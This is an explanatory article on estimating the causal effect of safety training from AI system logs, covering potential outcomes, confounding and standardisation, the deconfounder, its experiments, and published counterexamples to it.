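# Causal inference about safety training from logs of AI systems: the deconfounder and other factor-model methods

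## What it means for safety training to cause a change in a log

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with what an action would change, as opposed to what tends to occur alongside it. Developers of AI systems and outside researchers face causal questions whenever they read a log, which is a record of what systems did in use or testing, where nobody assigned the treatment at random. The treatment here is safety training, meaning any training step that developers intend to change how a model handles harmful, deceptive or unauthorised actions. After such a step, the log may contain fewer or more harmful answers, but the training may have had little to do with the change. Users may have started to send different requests, or the newer system may have been built on a more capable base model (the model after general training on text but before any safety training).

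A confounder is a variable that affects both the cause and the outcome, and it is hidden if nobody recorded it. Factor-model methods try to reconstruct hidden confounders from the correlations among variables that the log does contain. A prominent example is the deconfounder, which Wang and Blei proposed in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019). To judge whether such a method works, we must define the right answer, and people use "the effect of safety training" for two different quantities.

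### Potential outcomes

Most of the vocabulary comes from the potential outcomes framework, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational studies in 1974. The definitions below follow *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review that presents this framework alongside two others.

The unit is a single request that a user sends to an AI system. The cause, A, is 0 if the old checkpoint answers the request and 1 if the safety-trained checkpoint does. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the answer gives harmful help and 0 if it doesn't. Every request has two potential outcomes. Y(0) is the value Y would take if the old checkpoint answered, and Y(1) is the value it would take if the safety-trained checkpoint answered.

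The effect on one request is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals −1 where the trained checkpoint avoids a harmful answer that the old one would have given, 0 where the switch makes no difference, and +1 where the trained checkpoint does harm that the old one would not have done. The log contains only one of the two potential outcomes, because only one checkpoint answered. (Someone who still holds both checkpoints can sometimes run the other one on the stored request, which is called replay, but that adds something the log lacks.) Analysts therefore usually settle for the average causal effect:

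E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The effect of safety training on harmful compliance is what the rate of harmful compliance would have been if the trained checkpoint had answered every request in some population, minus what it would have been if the old checkpoint had answered the same requests.

The notation assumes consistency, meaning that a unit that received A = 1 shows the outcome Y(1). This makes sense only if A = 1 means one well-defined thing, and the label "safety training" is loose enough to violate this condition. Two laboratories may use it for quite different data and methods. A new checkpoint also often brings better coding skills or new standing instructions along with the safety training, in which case A = 1 stands for all of these changes together.

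The notation also assumes no interference, meaning that the treatment of one unit does not affect the outcomes of other units. Wang and colleagues give vaccination as the standard counterexample, since a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours took the vaccine. In logs, a user who gets a refusal from the trained checkpoint may reword the request and try again, perhaps with the old checkpoint, so the treatment of the earlier request affects the later request. Taking the whole conversation as the unit accounts for some of this interference, but not when the user opens a new conversation.

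### Replacing a checkpoint and repeating a procedure

A developer who reports that safety training cut harmful compliance may mean that replacing the old checkpoint with the new one lowered the rate of harmful compliance on the requests users send. An operator deciding whether to keep the new checkpoint in service needs to know only this effect. The developer may instead mean that the training procedure would lower the rate on average if it were run again from other random starting points, which is the effect a laboratory needs to know if it plans to use the same training on its next model.

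| | Replacing the checkpoint | Applying the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A request or conversation | A training run |
| Cause | Which of two saved models answers | Whether the run includes the safety training |
| Outcome | Whether the answer gives harmful help | The run's rate of harmful compliance on a fixed set of requests |
| Average over | Requests | Runs |

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, drew this distinction for BERT, an early language model from Google, using the words "artifact" and "procedure". They trained 25 copies that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the training examples, two things that a number called the seed controls. Write H(s) for the harmful-compliance rate of the run with seed s, and H′(s) for the rate of the same run with safety training added. Carried over to safety training, the effect in their paired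 design is

δ = E[H′(S)] − E[H(S)]

with both averages taken over seeds. One before-and-after pair of checkpoints supplies H′(s) − H(s) for a single s. Ten million conversations make that one difference very precise and still leave the analyst with one run, a clustering problem that matters again once the comparison covers many models.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) give a closely related definition in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. They fix a training recipe, which includes the architecture, the data and every other controllable part of training, and define the effect of a change as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. Their recipe includes the random seeds, so the seeds must be allowed to vary to get the average that Sellam and colleagues use. The ideal experiment would train many models with the change and many without,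 then compare the average outcomes. Nobody can afford to do this with the largest models.

The gap between the two effects depends on how much runs differ, and the evidence so far comes from fairly small models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter model fulfilled 73% of a benchmark's unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. They used ordinary instruction data rather than safety data, and in their main experiments fine-tuning raised harmfulness under every seed, so the seed changed the size of the effect but not its direction. Still, a spread of nine points would obscure a safety-training effect of three or four.

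*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three matched safety-training recipes on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 percentage points in the rate of unsafe answers and, on one test set, 8 points in the rate of refusing harmless requests. Two seeds give only a rough idea of the spread. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. Of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, they traced 49% to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later training.

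Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, consider an intermediate case. They take one finished model and ask how it would behave if the updates from a given training stage had not occurred while all the other stages ran as they did. If safety training came last, the model without it is the checkpoint from just before, and the effect equals that of replacing the checkpoint. If more training followed, no saved checkpoint gives that counterfactual model, so they approximate it mathematically instead of retraining. Either way, the result concerns one particular model, and they contrast it with methods that study the "average model" a dataset would produce.

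The obvious confounders also differ. They are the riskiness of each request when comparing requests, and the base model's ability or calendar time when comparing training runs. König and colleagues point out that newer models differ from older ones in both architecture and training data, so a comparison by architecture also picks up the effect of the data.

### A log in which the raw rates mislead

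Suppose a company runs an old checkpoint and a safety-trained one side by side, and each handles the same number of requests. A router sends most of the requests that look dangerous to the trained checkpoint.

| | Old checkpoint | Trained checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance on risky requests | 20% | 10% |
| Harmful compliance on benign requests | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of risky requests in its traffic | 10% | 50% |
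| Raw rate in the log | 2.9% | 5.25% |
| Rate on a common mix, 30% risky | 6.7% | 3.35% |

The old checkpoint's raw rate is 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%, and the trained checkpoint's is 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 0.5% = 5.25%. Anyone comparing these rates will conclude that safety training nearly doubled harmful compliance, although it halved the rate in both groups. Riskiness is a confounder because it affects both which checkpoint answers, through the router, and whether the answer does harm.

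The remedy is an old one, which epidemiologists call direct standardisation. Let X stand for the recorded riskiness. One compares the checkpoints within each level of X, then averages the differences using the same distribution of X for both:

average effect = Σ P(x) × { E[Y | A = 1, x] − E[Y | A = 0, x] }

As Wang and colleagues note, the raw comparison instead weights the trained checkpoint's rates by P(x | A = 1) and the old checkpoint's by P(x | A = 0). These different weights make the comparison wrong. With equal request volumes for the two checkpoints, 30% of all requests are risky. On that mix, the harmful compliance rate is 6.7% for the old checkpoint and 3.35% for the trained one, so safety training lowers it by 3.35 percentage points.

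That figure applies only to that population. On the traffic that the trained checkpoint received, the old checkpoint would have complied harmfully 10.5% of the time, so the effect is −5.25 percentage points. On the old checkpoint's traffic, the effect is −1.45 percentage points. The three figures are equally correct, and a report that gives one of them should name the mix of requests behind it.

Standardisation recovers the effect only under two further conditions. One is ignorability, which requires that, among requests with the same X, the checkpoint a request reached is independent of how each checkpoint would have answered it. Suppose the router also tends to send users who show signs of persistence to the trained checkpoint, and persistent users extract more harmful answers. Then the risky requests on the trained side are harder than those on the old side, and the adjusted figure understates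 the effect of the training. With several causes A1 to Am, ignorability must hold for all of them jointly. It cannot be confirmed from the log, as Wang and Blei stress, because it concerns the potential outcomes for every value of the causes, and the log holds only one of them per unit.

The other condition is overlap, or positivity, which requires every value of the cause under comparison to have some chance of occurring at each value of X. If the router had sent all risky requests to the trained checkpoint, the log would contain no answers to them from the old checkpoint, and the 20% in the table would be a guess. Overlap gets harder to satisfy as the number of causes grows. Ten on/off causes have 1,024 possible combinations, many of which may never appear in the log.

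### Variables that adjustment should leave alone

Adjusting for everything the log contains can make the estimate worse. Suppose safety training makes the model ask users why they want information, and the question discourages some of them. Asking is then a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. An analyst who compares only conversations without such a question leaves out part of the effect under study.

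Safety training can also change how risky the requests are. The first message of a conversation comes before any reply, so this checkpoint's answer to it can't have influenced it. Over several weeks, though, people may learn that the new checkpoint refuses and take their risky requests elsewhere. The shift in traffic is then an effect of the training, and a comparison that fixes the share of risky requests at 30% leaves it out, measuring only how the two checkpoints treat the same requests.

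A collider is a variable that two others affect, and holding it fixed or using it to select cases makes those two correlated. Suppose both checkpoints comply harmfully on 5% of requests, so training had no effect. The company stores every conversation with the new checkpoint, but from the old one it keeps all the harmful conversations and only a tenth of the rest. In the stored data, the old checkpoint's rate is about 34% and the new one's is 5%. Storage is a collider here because it depends on both the checkpoint and the outcome, so looking only at stored conversations makes the two correlated. König and colleagues describe the same mechanism in public benchmark scores, where some laboratories privately test many variants of a model and publish the best, so a high published score partly reflects how many variants a laboratory was able to test.

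### When nobody recorded the riskiness

If the log in this example records only the checkpoint and the outcome for each request, and not its riskiness, an analyst can still compute the overall compliance rates, 2.9% for the untrained checkpoint and 5.25% for the trained one. The explanation above fits those figures, but so do others. Training may have changed nothing, with both checkpoints complying on 20% of risky requests and 1% of benign ones, if about 22% of the trained checkpoint's requests were risky. Or both checkpoints may have received the same mix of requests, and training made things worse by raising the compliance rate 2.35 points.

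This is a failure of identification. An effect is identified when the assumptions, together with unlimited observed data, allow only one value for it. Estimation is the separate task of approximating that value from a finite sample, for instance by regression, matching or weighting. With a million independent requests per checkpoint, the gap of 2.35 points would have a margin of error of about 0.05 points. Even so precise an estimate could be consistent with a beneficial, useless or harmful training step, and a larger log would only shrink the margin. More assumptions or more variables might help, and factor methods use both. These methods need a log that records several causes because they rely on correlations among them.

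In a factor model, a few latent variables explain all the correlations among many observed ones. Each unit has a latent value Z, each observed variable A1 to Am depends on Z, and given Z the observed variables are independent of one another. Wang and Blei give the example of films, where certain actors keep appearing together because genre influences the whole cast. Suppose that 30% of the requests in a log are risky and that users can switch on a web browser and a code runner. Each tool is on in 80% of risky requests and 10% of benign ones, independently within each group. Overall each tool is on in 31% of requests, so if the two were unrelated, both would be on in 9.6%. Both are actually on in 19.9%, and riskiness accounts for the whole excess. Someone who knew these rates could also use the tools to estimate the probability that a request is risky, which is 96% if both are on, 43% if only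 one is, and 2% if neither is.

The deconfounder infers a latent value in this way from many causes at once and adjusts for it. The arithmetic doesn't establish that this value is riskiness, because a product that turns both tools on for programmers could produce the same 19.9% in the log.

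## How the deconfounder builds a stand-in for hidden confounders

In the last example, the two tools were on together more often than chance would predict, and nobody could tell from the log whether risky requests or programmers were the reason. Wang and Blei argue that if a latent variable accounts for all the correlation among the causes, adjusting for it removes the confounding, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the variable represents. They call this variable a substitute confounder, Z, and write its estimate for unit i as ẑᵢ.

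### From logged causes to an estimated effect

The analyst starts with a table of causes A1 to Am, one row per unit, and sets the outcome aside. The procedure is then:

1. Choose a factor model and fit it to the causes alone.
2. Hide some of the causes and test how well the model predicts them. If it does badly, choose another model.
3. Compute ẑᵢ for each unit, which is the expected value of Z given that unit's causes.
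4. Regress the outcome on the causes and ẑᵢ together, and check this regression on held-out data as well.
5. Use the regression to predict every unit's outcome under one setting of the causes, a, and under another, a′, then average the differences.

Any factor model will do at the start. For real-valued causes the simplest is probabilistic principal component analysis, or probabilistic PCA:

Zᵢₖ ~ N(0, λ²), for k = 1, …, K

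Aᵢⱼ | Zᵢ ~ N(Zᵢᵀθⱼ, σ²), for j = 1, …, m

N(μ, v) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. Each unit has K latent values, θⱼ measures how strongly cause j depends on each of them, and σ² is the variance of the noise specific to each cause.

Suppose the units are conversations and the log records three causes for each, all standardised: the length of the operator's standing instructions, the number of tools enabled and the number of attached files. With one latent value (K = 1) and λ², σ² and every θⱼ set to 1, the formula for ẑᵢ reduces to the sum of the causes divided by m + 1, so a conversation with the values 2, 1 and 0 has ẑᵢ = 0.75. Z is still quite uncertain with three causes, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around that estimate. With 99 causes, the standard deviation would be 0.1. As the number of causes grows towards infinity, they determine Z exactly. Wang and Blei assume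 this condition, called pinpointing, in their formal results.

The test of the factor model is a predictive check. For each unit the analyst hides a few causes at random, fits the model to the rest, and uses the visible causes to generate replacement values for the hidden ones. The check then compares how probable the model makes the true values and the generated ones:

t(a_held) = E[ log p(a_held | Z) | a_obs ]

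predictive score = P( t(a_rep) < t(a_held) )

Here a_obs stands for the visible causes, a_held for the true values of the hidden ones, and a_rep for the generated values. The ideal score is about 0.5, because the true values should look like typical output of the model. A score of 0.03 means that the true values are less probable under the model than nearly all the values it generates, so the model does not capture some pattern in the data. Wang and Blei accept any score above 0.1 and admit that the threshold is subjective.

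In the example with two tools, the code runner is on in 64% of the logged requests that have the browser on. A model with a latent riskiness predicts 64%, while a model that treats the tools as unrelated predicts 31%. Hiding the code-runner column and predicting it from the browser column would therefore show that the second model fits poorly.

A factor model can score well and still be unusable. If its latent variable Z copies all the causes, the model can reproduce any distribution of causes, but no cause can vary once Z is fixed, so overlap fails and the analyst has nothing to compare. Wang and Blei therefore recommend choosing the model with the least capacity among those that pass, which usually means the one with the fewest latent dimensions.

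For the regression they use two linear outcome models:

f(a, ẑ) = βᵀa + γᵀẑ

f(a, ẑ) = βᵀa + γᵀâ(ẑ)

The term â(ẑ) holds the reconstructed causes, the values that the factor model expects for the unit's causes given ẑ. In the conversation above, all three are 0.75. In either model βⱼ is the estimated effect of raising cause j by one unit. The final averaging is the standardisation used earlier for recorded riskiness, with ẑᵢ in its place:

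average effect = (1/n) Σ { f(a, ẑᵢ) − f(a′, ẑᵢ) }

With a linear model, the γ term cancels, leaving βᵀ(a − a′). Other regressions, such as random forests, would also fit into the procedure.

With the reconstructed causes in the regression, β depends on how much each cause differs from its reconstruction (1.25, 0.25 and −0.75 in the example). Wang and Blei liken these differences to instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only through a cause and share no confounder with it. The method doesn't use the variation that the causes have in common, so its estimates are noisier than those of an ordinary regression. Wang and Blei describe this as trading bias for variance. To measure the extra uncertainty, they draw several values of Zᵢ from its distribution given the causes, refit the regression for each and pool the results. Because ẑᵢ is a function of the causes, the data may not be able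 to separate β from γ, and their Theorems 6 to 8 add conditions under which particular effects are identified.

### The argument for adjusting for Z

A confounder that affects several causes makes them correlated, as riskiness does with the two tools. This correlation doesn't depend on how strongly the confounder affects the outcome, so the analyst can look for such a confounder by examining only the causes.

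Now suppose that the factor model fits, so that the causes are independent given Z:

p(a1, …, am | z) = p(a1 | z) × … × p(am | z)

Suppose also that some hidden confounder U affects two of the causes and that Z does not capture it. U would then vary among units with the same value of Z, making the two causes correlated given Z, which contradicts the equation. Wang and Blei conclude that Z contains every multi-cause confounder, meaning that anyone who knew Z could work out U. The method depends mainly on this inference, and critics have since given counterexamples to it.

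Z must also leave out mediators, since adjusting for them would remove part of the effect. The factor model never uses the outcome, and Wang and Blei infer from this that Z can't contain a mediator. That is their main reason for fitting the factor model separately from the outcome model. Fitting them separately also lets the factor model use units with no recorded outcome. If human graders have judged only a sample of a company's logged answers for harm, the company could still fit the factor model to all of its requests.

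A confounder that affects only one of the causes produces no correlation among them, so the argument can't reach it. Wang and Blei have to assume that no such confounder exists, or that the analyst has recorded every one of them among the covariates X. They call the assumption single ignorability:

Aⱼ ⊥ Y(a) | X, for each j separately

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Ordinary ignorability requires the same independence for all the causes jointly. Read literally, the formula excludes more than they intend, because riskiness that affects both tools also makes each tool on its own dependent on the potential outcomes. In an appendix, they give a weaker condition they say is enough. Roughly, conditioning on X and the smallest variable that makes Aⱼ independent of the other causes must also make Aⱼ independent of the potential outcomes.

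They find the assumption more plausible when a dataset has many causes. A famous director, for instance, attracts capable actors and makes films that earn more. If the data include several of those actors, the director's fame is a multi-cause confounder, but if they include only one, it is a single-cause confounder and the method can't remove it. This can easily happen in a log that compares checkpoints. If user persistence, which guided the router in the earlier example, affects no other logged cause, it confounds only the choice of checkpoint, which is the cause the analyst wants to study. A factor model of the causes will not capture user persistence in that case.

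The deconfounder also has trouble with causes that affect one another, because they are correlated even without a confounder. If A2 equals A1 plus noise, the only Z that makes them independent is a copy of one of them, and such a Z violates overlap. Wang and Blei therefore recommend the method for causes that don't affect each other. Treating both the checkpoint and browser use as causes would go against this recommendation if safety training makes the model open its browser less often.

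If all these conditions hold, along with consistency, no interference and overlap, then Z and X together give ignorability, and the analyst can treat ẑᵢ like a recorded confounder. The proof of ignorability in the 2019 preprint doesn't use pinpointing, but the revised proof in the journal version's *Supplementary Material* does, which makes the method more demanding for a log with few causes. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Multiple Causal Inference with Bayesian Factor Models* (2020), adds a separate justification that treats some of the causes as proxy variables for the hidden confounder, and devotes a chapter to the debate with the method's critics.

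### Precursors in genetics

Geneticists had been adjusting for latent variables in this way for years. In a genome-wide association study, researchers look for genetic variants that influence a trait such as height. The causes are positions on the genome where people commonly differ, often hundreds of thousands of them. Each takes the value 0, 1 or 2, which is the number of copies of the less common variant a person carries. Ancestry is the standard confounder. If a variant with no effect on height is common in a population whose members are tall for other reasons, it will correlate with height in any sample that mixes this population with others.

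Wang and Blei present several of the standard remedies as versions of the deconfounder. In 2006 Price and colleagues proposed using principal components of the genotype matrix, which has a row for each person and a column for each position. The leading components are the few patterns that account for most of the variation shared across positions. The geneticist subtracts from each genotype the part that these components predict and relates the trait to what is left. This procedure is equivalent to the regression with reconstructed causes.

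A linear mixed model instead adds a random term for each person to the regression for the trait. The more genetically similar two people are, the more strongly their terms correlate. Geneticists compute this similarity from the same genotypes and store it in a "kinship matrix". People with common ancestry get similar terms, so the terms account for differences in the trait that ancestry explains. Wang and Blei treat these terms as equivalent to the latent values of a one-dimensional PCA. Other geneticists estimate what share of each person's ancestry comes from each of several populations and include those shares in the regression.

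These methods were designed for a particular confounder. Wang and Blei claim that a well-fitting factor model also captures confounders that nobody has thought of.

Ancestry suits factor-model methods unusually well. It shifts the frequency of variants all over the genome, so it rarely confounds only one cause, and 100,000 positions provide plenty of information about a few latent values. People inherit their genomes before they develop the trait, so the trait can't affect the causes. Wang and Blei also think that the effect of a variant often doesn't depend on a person's ancestry.

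Logs of AI systems are less favourable in each of these respects. They may record a few dozen settings instead of 100,000 positions, and a user may adjust a setting because of an earlier answer. The confounder can also change the effect itself, as riskiness did in the earlier two-checkpoint example.

### The smoking study

Wang and Blei tested the deconfounder on smoking, genetics and films. The figures here come from their preprint dated 16 April 2019.

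The smoking study uses real causes and a simulated outcome, so the true effects are known. The causes are the marital status, total exposure to smoking and last age of smoking of 9,708 people in a 1987 survey of medical spending in the United States. Each person's simulated medical expenses are a weighted sum of these three variables plus noise. The study then hides the last age of smoking, which is correlated with the other two variables, and tests whether the effects of marital status and exposure can still be recovered.

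With only two causes left, the factor models were limited to a single latent value, Z. A linear model failed the predictive check with a score of 0.03, while a quadratic one, in which each cause depends on Z and Z², passed with 0.12. The table gives the combined error of the two estimated effects, in hundredths.

| Adjustment | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.19 | 0.28 | 24.48 |
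| Reconstructed causes, linear factor model | 20.02 | 4.77 | 24.80 |
| ẑ, quadratic factor model | 17.77 | 5.59 | 23.36 |
| Reconstructed causes, quadratic factor model | 11.55 | 5.95 | 17.51 |
| Reconstructed causes, quadratic factor model, plus recorded covariates | 14.47 | 7.55 | 22.03 |
| Hidden age variable observed | 5.06 | 0.07 | 5.14 |

The best version of the deconfounder halved the squared bias but raised the variance about twentyfold. On balance, it closed 36% of the gap between ignoring the confounder and observing it. An analyst could have chosen this version without knowing the truth, because the regression with reconstructed causes scored 0.18 on its own predictive check, while the regression with ẑ scored 0.05. Quadratic models with two or three latent values also passed, but their errors were larger.

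The 5.06 for the benchmark in the last row is a little odd, because the benchmark fits the same linear equation that generated the expenses, and ordinary least squares on 9,708 people would have almost no bias. The approximate fitting methods that Wang and Blei use throughout may account for it.

The quadratic form affects identification as well as fit. The *Supplementary Material* proves that two causes are enough to identify the effects if the factor model is quadratic and the outcome model is linear, both with normal noise. The squared term gives the shared variation a different distribution from the noise. The proof doesn't carry over to a linear factor model, and real survey variables may not follow a quadratic one.

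They also repeated the study with a third cause, equal to marital status plus noise, so that no valid substitute confounder could exist. Both factor models still passed the predictive check, with scores of 0.28 (linear) and 0.20 (quadratic), so the scores alone would not have alerted an analyst to the problem. The mean squared error of the four deconfounder estimates ranged from 41.80 to 46.96, compared with 41.90 with no adjustment. Wang and Blei point to the reduced bias and treat the much larger variance as a warning that overlap is close to failing.

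### Simulated genomes

For the genetic study, Wang and Blei simulated genotypes under eleven sets of assumptions about how populations mix, with 100 datasets for each. They generated each person's trait from a small share of the genetic variants, the person's population group and noise, then hid the group. In the strong-signal setting, the variants contributed 40% of the trait's variance, the group 40% and noise 20%. In the weak-signal setting, the shares were 10%, 20% and 70%.

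The table shows the root mean squared error of the estimated effects, in hundredths, for three of the simulations. In two of them, people come from three distinct populations, and in the other their ancestry varies with where they live. The deep exponential family is a factor model with several layers of latent variables.

| Method | Three populations, strong signal | Spatial ancestry, strong signal | Three populations, weak signal |
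|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 49.66 | 47.47 | 6.55 |
| Linear mixed model | 46.22 | 47.35 | 6.54 |
| Probabilistic PCA | 46.05 | 47.61 | 6.52 |
| Gaussian mixture | 47.33 | 47.55 | 6.54 |
| Deep exponential family | 41.05 | 46.95 | 6.47 |
| Group observed | 40.27 | 44.22 | 6.54 |

The first column is the preprint's best evidence for the method. The deep exponential family had the highest predictive score there, 0.18, and came close to the regression that includes the group. The Gaussian mixture scored 0.01 and did worst of the factor models, though it did better than no adjustment.

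The spatial ancestry setting was harder. Wang and Blei write that all their factor models beat the unadjusted regression there, but in the simulation shown here, probabilistic PCA and the Gaussian mixture did slightly worse. Both scored below 0.1 on the check, which would have ruled them out.

We can learn little about confounding from the weak-signal results, because even observing the group improves the error by only 0.01. The deep exponential family did better than the regression that includes the group. It can hardly have removed more confounding, so a more likely reason is that the added terms change the regression's penalty on large coefficients.

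The preprint and the *Supplementary Material* also describe these simulations differently. The preprint describes 100,000 variants in every setting, 1% of them with an effect. The *Supplementary Material* gives 5,000 variants for the strong-signal setting and an effect for 10% of the variants in the weak-signal one. Both report the same error figures, so the later description, in the *Supplementary Material*, is presumably a correction.

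Wang and Blei also deleted a random share of the variants and applied the deep exponential family to the rest. The fewer variants they kept, the closer the model's error came to that of the unadjusted regression. They explain that a confounder of many causes becomes a single-cause confounder when the data contain only one of the causes it affects. Having fewer causes also gives less information about Z, so either problem may explain the loss of accuracy. Both are concerns for a log with a few dozen fields.

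### Film casts and revenue

The film study uses no simulated data, so there are no known effects to compare its estimates with. Wang and Blei estimated how much each actor adds to the logarithm of a film's revenue, using 2,828 films and the 901 actors who had appeared in at least five of them. Probabilistic PCA, Poisson factorisation (a factor model for counts) and a deep exponential family passed the predictive check with scores between 0.12 and 0.15. A Gaussian mixture failed with a score below 0.01.

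The true effects were unknown, so they tested how well each model predicted the revenues of unusual films. They reasoned that a model with the right causal effects should stay accurate when the mix of casts changes, while a purely predictive model may not. They held out a tenth of the non-English films and measured the average log-likelihood of the revenues (higher is better). It was −2.5 for the unadjusted regression, −2.1 with recorded covariates such as genre, and −1.5 or −1.6 with the deconfounder. The ranking was similar for films from uncommon genres. On a random sample of all films, the deconfounder did slightly worse than the unadjusted regression, −1.2 against −1.1, as they had expected.

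This is indirect evidence about the actors' effects, because the predictions also use the reconstructed cast. The reconstructed cast may carry information about a film's language or genre, which could improve the predictions even if the estimated effects of individual actors were no more accurate. Other researchers have since re-analysed the same films.

Wang and Blei found that with the deconfounder, Arnold Schwarzenegger, Robert De Niro and Brad Pitt dropped out of the 25 actors with the largest estimated contributions, and Cate Blanchett and Owen Wilson were among those who joined. The casts whose estimated contribution fell most included those of all the *X-Men*, *Avengers* and *Ocean's* films. Belonging to a series isn't recorded in the data but is a plausible confounder, since sequels bring back the same actors and studios make them when they expect a profit. But the returning actors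 may also be part of why a series earns so much, and without known effects nobody can tell whether the deconfounder lowered their estimates by the right amount.

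## Whether explaining the correlations among causes removes confounding

The argument for the deconfounder passes from one kind of independence to another. A factor model that fits the log supplies a variable Z for which

A1, …, Am are independent of one another, given Z.

Provided that no hidden confounder affects only one cause, Wang and Blei conclude that

(A1, …, Am) ⊥ Y(a) | Z.

That conclusion is ignorability, and Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) rejected the inference to it as a foundational error in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*. In a follow-up note, *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020), they traced the error to two mistakes. One is inferring independence given Z from independence given the true confounder U. The other is inferring that the causes are jointly independent of the potential outcome because each cause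 is independent of it separately.

### Two coins

An example adapted from their note shows how much confounding can remain. Let V and A1 be independent fair coin tosses, coded 0 or 1. Let A2 be 1 if A1 and V differ and 0 otherwise, and let the outcome Y equal V regardless of the causes A1 and A2.

| V | A1 | A2 | Y | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
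| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

In a log, for example, V = 1 could mean that a request is risky, A1 = 1 that the safety-trained checkpoint answers it, and A2 = 1 that the operator adds strict safety instructions. Suppose the operator adds these instructions to risky requests answered by the old checkpoint and to benign requests answered by the safety-trained one. Suppose also that every risky request ends in harm and no benign one does, so neither the checkpoint nor the instructions affect whether harm occurs.

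A1 is independent of V by construction. A2 is also independent of V, because it equals 1 half the time at either value of V. The two causes are independent of each other too, because all four combinations are equally common. A factor model therefore has no correlation to explain, and its latent variable can be a constant. A model of two independent fair coins predicts held-out causes as well as any model could.

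Yet the two causes together reveal V, which is 1 whenever they differ. In the log, the outcome is always 0 at (0,0) and always 1 at (0,1), so adding the strict instructions at the old checkpoint appears to raise harm by 1, although the true effect is 0. Only joint ignorability fails here. Single ignorability holds, both in the form given by Wang and Blei's formula and in the weaker form from their appendix.

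The error depends on which combinations are compared. Moving from (1,0) to (1,1) appears to lower the outcome by 1, so a linear regression with no interaction term, like those in Wang and Blei's experiments, would average the two errors and give the right answer by luck.

Ogburn and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the factor model does have correlations to explain. Z is a fair coin flip, and the causes take the values 0 or 1 when Z = 0 and the values 0 or 2 when Z = 1. The causes are therefore correlated, and Z accounts for all of the correlation. Within each value of Z, however, the pattern of the table repeats, and knowing both causes is still enough to infer the outcome.

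Ogburn and colleagues make a more general claim, that no fact about the observed data alone can be informative about ignorability. In the coin example, the same log could come from a second world without V, where A1 and A2 are unrelated coin tosses and a difference between them causes the outcome to be 1. Ignorability holds in that world, and the effect of moving from (0,0) to (0,1) is 1. We can construct a world that satisfies ignorability and reproduces the data for any log by giving every unit a potential outcome Y(a) drawn from the outcomes logged under a, regardless of which causes the unit received. So we can't refute ignorability from a log, and the coins show that a log consistent with ignorability can come from a world where it fails.

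### Which confounders leave a correlation

V affects only one of the two causes, so in ordinary language it is a single-cause confounder, which Wang and Blei exclude. A1 also affects A2, and they advise against using the method on causes that affect one another. But the same table can arise without either feature. Suppose there are four equally common types of customer, and the type fixes the checkpoint, the instructions and the riskiness of the request. The causes don't affect each other, and the type is a multi-cause confounder because it affects both of them and the outcome. It still produces no correlation between the causes, contrary to the claim that every multi-cause confounder produces one.

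Ogburn and colleagues give another way this can happen, in which a confounder splits into independent parts that each affect one cause. For example, a riskiness score could be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with cause A1 equal to 1 when the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and cause A2 equal to 1 when the score is between 0.25 and 0.5 or above 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The score affects both causes, but they are independent of each other. If the outcome equals the score and the causes have no effect on it, the average outcome is still 0.75 when A1 = 1 and 0.25 when A1 = 0. Ogburn and colleagues call their example pathological but expect counterexamples to be the rule, because a model of the causes alone gives little information about how the causes relate to the outcome.

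Wang and Blei's formula excludes the riskiness score, because each cause on its own depends on the potential outcome, but their verbal condition allows it, because the score affects two causes. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, identified the underlying difficulty, which is that one multi-cause confounder can be redescribed as several single-cause confounders, and several single-cause confounders can be combined into one that affects many causes. A researcher who assumes there are no single-cause confounders therefore needs to know the causal structure, including the hidden part of it.

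A defender can reply that these examples rely on exact cancellation. Causal inference often assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, not because influences happen to cancel. Imai and Jiang think the deconfounder needs this assumption anyway, since otherwise more than one factor model may fit the causes. The argument also looks stronger once the causal structure is given. Wang and Blei (2019) restate it in *Multiple Causes* for an assumed causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. D'Amour (2019) likewise accepts the step in *Comment* for a graph in which a shared confounder affects the causes and the outcome, with no single-cause confounders. The example with four types of customer appears to fit that graph, so his result probably needs faithfulness as well.

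Faithfulness rules out a correlation of exactly zero but not a very small one. If 52% of requests in the coin example were risky instead of 50%, the two causes would have a correlation of −0.04, and the apparent effect of moving from (0,0) to (0,1) would still be 1. The strength of the correlation among the causes is therefore a poor guide to the amount of bias. An analyst goes ahead if a test finds no remaining dependence among the causes, but D'Amour warns that this result is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected such dependence. Tests of conditional independence are known to be weak, and in some settings no good test exists.

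### The replies and what each side concedes

Wang and Blei replied in 2019 that their paper contained no foundational errors. Their defence relies on pinpointing, the condition that the causes determine Z exactly. They argue that a pinpointed Z can't break a multi-cause confounder into single-cause parts, as in the riskiness example, because Z can't contain anything that relates to only one cause. By the same reasoning, Z couldn't contain a mediator through which a single cause acts.

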